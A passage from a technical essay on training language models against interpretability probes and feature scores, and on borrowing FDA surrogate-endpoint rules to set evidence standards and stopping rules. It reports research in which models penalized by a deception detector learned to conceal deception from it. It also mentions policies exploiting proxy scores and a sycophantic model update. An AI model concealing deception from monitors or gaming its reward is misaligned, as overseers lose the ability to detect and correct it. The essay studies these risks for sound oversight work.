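Toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. Penalties up to a thousand times stronger gave rates between 32% and 37%, with no consistent trend. The probe used in the loss detected toxicity slightly less well than after ordinary training (an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.97), but a newly trained probe reached 0.97. Using the score this directly was therefore less effective than the other methods in this experiment. However, the imitation task trained the model on toxic text, which worked against the penalty, and the preference experiment had no such conflict.

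### The dispute over training on interpretability

Many AI safety researchers think developers shouldn't train on internal readings at all, and some call doing so "the most forbidden technique". They hope to use interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, to check whether a finished model is honest, and they worry that training on a reading will make it useless for that check. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an ICML 2026 paper, gives this worry some support. It reports that models penalized by an internal deception detector sometimes learned to conceal deception instead of becoming honest.

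Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and he sees no reason in principle to accept proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may also be much easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He doesn't claim that developers should already use these methods in their most advanced models. He says he doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm, and he wants experiments to find out.

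Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also gives technical reasons. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail, and says they fail because they work against what the training data teaches. If the data rewards a behavior and the developer blocks one internal route to it, the model learns another. Goodfire prefers methods that leave the model an easier way to comply, which it calls "not fighting backprop", after the algorithm that computes weight changes. Its main example is RLFR, where the policy could raise its reward by writing better repairs but not by changing its own activations.

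Critics mainly argue that training on a model's activations leaves developers with no deeper level to test. A developer who trains on outputs can still examine the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and then sees no sign of bad behavior, they can't easily tell whether the behavior has gone or the measurement has stopped working. One critic who replied to Nanda adds that companies tend to use whatever works until somebody proves that it does damage, so they would probably adopt a method that seemed to stop a model from cheating, even without an independent detector to confirm the result.

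Goodfire proposes that developers train with faster tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and test with slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. Slower tools are practical for testing because it happens only once before release. Goodfire concedes that the tools share some assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be, and that all such solutions are still hypothetical. Nanda similarly replies that interpretability is a collection of methods, and that damage to one needn't spread to the rest. He also doubts that the test is as valuable as the critics assume, because nobody yet has a lie detector he would trust. That is fair for current tools, but it doesn't answer critics who want to protect better tools that researchers may develop later.

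Nanda himself opposes regularly retraining the probe during training, as Han and colleagues did. If the probe stays fixed, he expects that researchers could probably fit a new one afterwards. If it keeps adapting, training may eventually push the model toward activations that no probe can use. A commenter objected that if a new probe can still read the activations after they first shift, later shifts will probably be readable too, so retraining the probe is no riskier than training against one in the first place. Nanda replied that each round of retraining adds pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe. Han and colleagues could have tested this by fitting unrelated probes to their trained policies, but they report no attempt to do so.

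Nanda also points out that an ordinary reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on a network's last layer. Developers have trained on such rewards for years, apparently without ruining interpretability. This is a strong argument against banning every use of activations, but a much weaker defense of using the activations of the policy being trained, because reward models are normally separate networks that read the policy's text.

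The experiments with toxicity and hallucination support Nanda and Goodfire so far, because the probes still worked after training in both. But toxicity and factual errors are visible in the text, so a developer has other ways to catch them. The critics care most about deception, where the internal reading may be the only evidence.

For an approval score, the disagreement matters mainly when the activations come from the live model. A score computed from a frozen copy does not directly reward the policy for rearranging its own activations. Training on that score can still make some tests unreliable, because a second probe fitted to the same labels probably shares the first one's mistakes and will give high scores to the same bad replies. When the score comes from the live model, or the loss is differentiated through the activations, the critics' objection fully applies, and the developer gains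 little because people approve of the text, not the activations.

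## Setting the evidence required and the rule for stopping

Before using a score in training, a developer has to decide how much evidence is enough and what result would end the run. Drug regulators make both decisions whenever a company wants to rely on a surrogate, and their rules and mistakes are a useful starting point.

### How regulators grade a surrogate

The evidence behind a surrogate determines how a drug company can use it. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* uses the three classes from the working group's glossary: candidate, reasonably likely and validated. A candidate surrogate cannot support either accelerated or ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" can support *accelerated approval*, under a legal definition quoted in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.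 A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval.

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the HIV epidemic, for serious conditions without good treatments. Patients get the drug early, and the company must then complete a confirmatory trial, which normally measures a true endpoint.

FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) says that whether a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit is a matter of judgment. The best support is a trial-level association, meaning that among treatments that help patients, those that change the surrogate more also bring larger benefits. A correlation between the surrogate and outcomes among patients isn't enough, and the guidance cites the failures of drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats or raised HDL. Evidence from closely related drugs counts for more, and the agency may expect the surrogate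 to change by some minimum amount.

The agency hasn't always held to such a minimum. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes its approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which patients lack a muscle protein called dystrophin. Key agency staff thought a drug would need to bring dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level. In trials of eteplirsen it stayed below 1%, but the agency approved the drug in 2016. The company missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells eteplirsen.

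Under the draft guidance on accelerated approval, the confirmatory trial must, with few exceptions, be under way before approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that this means the trial has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making progress towards it. The company must report on the trial about every 180 days, and the drug's label must describe the uncertainty about its benefits. The agency can withdraw approval if the company delays the trial, the trial fails to confirm a benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or the company promotes it misleadingly. If an adequate confirmatory trial is infeasible, the agency should not consider accelerated approval. In May 2026, the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) noted that the agency had not yet published a final version of the guidance but was already building on the draft.

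### How often later trials confirmed the benefit

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed up 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. This was their status in November 2024:

| Status | Drug uses | Shown to extend survival |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 | 25 |
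| Confirmatory trial still running | 23 | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 27 |

For 33 of the 90, nobody yet knows whether patients live longer, in some cases because the trials had no comparison group. Of the other 57, 27 (47%) extended survival. The share is similar when improvements in quality of life also count. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports an earlier study of 46 approvals, in which 43% had improved either survival or quality of life.

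The agency converted the remaining 26 of the 51 using surrogate endpoints. A second surrogate only weakly confirms the first, because both can miss the same harm. Developers run a similar risk when they train on an internal score and then have a language model judge the result. Most of the experiments on feature scores did this.

Accelerated approval has also done a lot of good. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave about 179,000 Medicare patients a total of 76,000 extra years of life, although three approvals account for 68% of that gain. But slow confirmation meant that more patients received drugs that didn't help. Among breast cancer drugs, conversion to regular approval or withdrawal took an average of 36 months for uses that didn't extend survival, compared with 16 months for uses that did.

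Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that surrogates predict a treatment's benefits and not its risks. Bevacizumab delayed the growth of breast cancer but did not extend survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment itself. A developer should therefore count harmful replies separately, since an approval score may not reveal them.

The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows another way to misuse a surrogate. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval because the evidence of clinical benefit was inadequate. In 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval instead, because the drug cleared amyloid plaque from the brain. But a surrogate is supposed to stand in for clinical evidence that doesn't exist yet, and researchers had already collected that evidence for aducanumab. Similarly, a high feature score is no reason to keep a trained policy that people dislike.

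Ciani and colleagues report that trials with surrogate outcomes overestimate treatment effects by more than 40%, based on a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46. If trials of outcomes that matter to patients found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.5, similar trials with a surrogate as the main outcome would find a factor of about 2.2. The comparison is between different trials, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the treatments. The same ratio may not apply to feature scores, but developers should expect a smaller approval gain when people judge the replies than the scores predict.

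### What trial reports have to disclose

Researchers have often not reported how good their surrogates are. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, of which 107 used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only about a third of those 107 discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

Two reporting standards from 2024 respond to calls for researchers to say plainly that an outcome is a surrogate, explain why they chose it and discuss its limitations. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* modifies nine items in the usual checklist for trial plans. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* modifies nine items in the checklist for finished trials and adds two. Both standards draw on a survey of about 200 people from 30 countries, including statisticians,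 patients, regulators and journal editors, and on a meeting that settled the disputed items by vote.

Neither standard covers which validation methods to use or requires researchers to change a trial's design. Both encourage researchers to measure the true outcome as well, even in a trial too small to give a firm answer, because the data can help validate the surrogate later and may reveal harm. One item in CONSORT-Surrogate concerns telling participants that the trial uses a surrogate. CONSORT-Surrogate found no published report that did this well, so it adapts an example from a protocol.

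### A validation file for a feature score

A developer could keep similar information in a *validation file*, which states what a score is for and how well it has done on each test. This is a proposal adapted from medical practice, not an existing rule. Here is an invented example for a score that a developer wants to use as the sole reward:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| True endpoint | Win rate against the starting model, judged by adult users in the US who have ten minutes to look up facts |
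| Score | Linear probe on layer 20, fitted to 4,000 labelled pairs |
| Reader | Frozen copy of the starting model, given every document the policy sees |
| Permitted training | One named algorithm, up to a KL divergence of 10 per whole reply |
| Single outputs | Picks the preferred reply in 61% of 8,000 pairs, and in 56% when the worse reply has the richer style |
| Before and after training | At equal scores, the trained model wins 50% of 2,400 comparisons (48% to 52%) |
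| Many training runs | In 12 runs, the score had to rise 18 points to predict a gain in approval with 95% confidence. Approval fell in one run |
| Outputs that optimization favors | 500 labels revealed invented citations. The developer corrected the score and repeated the other tests |
| Serious errors | 0.1% of replies before training, with a stated limit for the trained policy |
| Untested | Other languages, medical questions, longer training, the live model's activations |

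The entries on the endpoint, the reader and the permitted training define the context of use. The developer should write down the passing mark for each test before running it. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to accept whatever result comes back, as the agency did with eteplirsen. The file should also list every training run that used the score, including abandoned ones.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much influence the score has:

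| Use of the score | Evidence needed first | Nearest medical class |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a run | The score predicts people's choices between replies to the same prompt, including pairs where style and quality conflict | Candidate |
| Choosing among finished replies | People also prefer the chosen replies to randomly picked ones | Candidate, plus a direct test |
| Ranking pairs for preference training, or one factor in a reward | A small training run passes the comparison at equal scores, and people have judged the replies that stronger optimization would favor | Reasonably likely |
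| Sole reward, from a frozen copy | The score also predicts approval across many runs, including kinds of run left out of the fit | Validated |
| Reward or loss from the live model | The same evidence from runs of exactly that kind, plus a check that doesn't rely on the same activations | None |

Using the score to choose among finished replies needs less evidence because a developer can test it directly. If people prefer the highest-scoring of 16 replies to a random one, the method works for those prompts, even if the score predicts approval poorly elsewhere.

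A developer can have people judge any policy after training. If they reject a policy trained on a bad score, the developer wastes some computing, but the policy never reaches users. This is a fair reason not to demand too much evidence before small experiments. But the final judgments can miss rare errors and anything that raters don't notice. They also become less reliable if the developer keeps training new policies until one passes.

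A demanding standard can also backfire. According to the Institute for Progress, the US system is strictest with surrogates under review for qualification, as the long wait for bone density showed, and rarely audits old ones. A 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer found that 22 had no published meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong support.

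If only feature scores required a validation file, many developers would probably use an ordinary reward model or a language model judge instead. Those are also surrogates for human approval, so it makes sense to ask for the same evidence for them.

### The check during training

Although a drug company with a validated surrogate doesn't need a confirmatory trial, a developer should run a confirmatory check even with a well-supported score. Training keeps selecting for replies that the score overrates, and it may produce some that no earlier run did.

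The check needs a panel of people from the group named in the file. At planned points in the run, they compare the current policy's replies with the starting model's. Nobody should use the panel's judgments to fit the score, correct it or choose between versions of it. If the developer wants to use some of them as labels, the panel needs to judge new prompts.

The developer also has to set the stopping rule in advance. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but such an impression is easy to overrule when other results look good. A win rate below a stated limit is much harder to dismiss. In medical trials, a data safety monitoring board reviews the early results and decides whether the trial should continue. A developer could similarly let people who aren't responsible for the training run decide whether to stop it.

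Trials with planned early looks at the data have a group sequential design. *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval* explains that such designs can end a trial early if a drug is ineffective or overwhelmingly effective. CAST and ILLUMINATE both ended early because patients were dying. But each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. If each look has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless run, five independent looks have a 23% chance of stopping it.

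Suppose a developer plans five looks and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% equally, so each look gets 1%. The developer also wants a 90% chance of noticing, at any one look, that the win rate has fallen to 45%. The number of comparisons needed at each look is:

n = ((2.33 + 1.28) × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,300

Here 2.33 corresponds to the 1% false-alarm rate and 1.28 to the 90% chance of detection. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of one comparison, and 0.05 is the fall that the developer wants to detect. Training stops if the win rate is below:

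0.5 − 2.33 × 0.5 / √1,300 ≈ 46.8%

Five looks require 6,500 comparisons in total, or about 217 hours of judging at two minutes each. Without the correction, 860 comparisons per look would be enough, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five looks would be 23%.

Medical trials can use less strict corrections because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results overlap. In training, the policy changes between looks, so the developer needs new comparisons of the current policy each time. Because these looks are independent, the Bonferroni method is only slightly stricter than necessary, with an overall false-alarm rate of 4.9%.

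This rule lets training continue unless there is evidence of harm. A stricter rule would stop training unless there is evidence that approval has not fallen by more than a small amount, such as 3 points. With 950 comparisons per look, the developer would continue only if the win rate was at least 49.7%, which puts the lower confidence limit at 47%. The two rules treat policies very differently:

| True win rate | Chance of passing one look, first rule | Chance of passing one look, stricter rule |
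|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 99% | 58% |
| 53% | Almost 100% | 98% |

The stricter rule costs less and is much better at catching harm. A policy with a true win rate of 53% still has about a 90% chance of passing all five looks. The rule often stops runs that leave approval unchanged, but there is little reason to continue those. The looser rule makes more sense at the first look, when training may not have had time to help.

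Neither rule detects a policy's win rate reaching 58% and then falling back to 53%. The panel can detect such a drop by also comparing each version with the previous one, but this nearly doubles the judging and needs its own allowance for false alarms.

Serious errors need a separate limit because they may be too rare to affect the win rate. If 0.1% of the starting model's replies contain one, 1,300 replies should contain about 1.3. Five or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so five is a reasonable limit. If training raised the rate to 1%, the developer would almost certainly see at least five. Raters can count only the errors they recognize. For example, someone judging clinical notes would need the transcript of the visit.

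The first look should come early. The model trained on legal questions had lost much of its accuracy by step 45 of 476, but with five evenly spaced looks, the first would have come at step 95. It is better to space the looks by distance from the starting model, with an extra one soon after training begins.

When a run crosses a limit, the developer should stop it and go back to the last version that passed. If the next step is open to negotiation, stopping can be delayed, as has happened with drug withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that it took 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, after the company contested the decision. Under the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022, a contested withdrawal of a myeloma drug took 7 months.

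Starting again after a failure also weakens the check. Suppose a training method always ends with a win rate of 45%, and the harm appears only at the last look. Under the first rule, the method has a 10% chance of passing each time, so the chance of at least one pass in seven attempts is better than even. Under the stricter rule, that chance is about 1%. The file has to include abandoned runs because a pass on the seventh attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

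### What voids a validation

A validation covers one context of use. When something changes, the developer doesn't always have to repeat every test, and results from a similar setting still count for something, much as regulators give weight to trials of closely related drugs. These changes should suspend the permission to train until the developer has repeated the relevant tests:

- A new base model as the reader voids everything, because a probe's weights only make sense for the network it was fitted to. If only the policy changes and the old frozen copy still does the reading, the score's accuracy has to be checked on the new policy's replies, and the training tests need repeating.
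- A new algorithm or a weaker penalty leaves the results on single outputs intact but voids those from training runs. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models that were good at picking the best of several replies sometimes did badly in reinforcement learning.
- Training beyond the permitted distance needs new judgments on the outputs that the extra pressure favors, and new looks by the panel.
- New users or new kinds of prompt change the true endpoint, so the developer has to collect new labels and repeat every test that involves human judgment.
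- A corrected or refitted score is a new score. It needs new tests on single outputs and at least one new training run.
- Switching from a frozen copy to the live model voids all the evidence from training, because the policy can then raise the score without improving the text.

Validations also go out of date even when the training setup stays the same. A reply that correctly names South Africa's president will be wrong once the president changes, and people may tire of a style they once liked. Ayupova and colleagues describe how the European Medicines Agency gives drugs with uncertain benefits a conditional authorization that lasts one year, then renews it annually until further data confirm the benefit. A validation file could also have an expiry date, and renewing it could require a fresh sample of human judgments.
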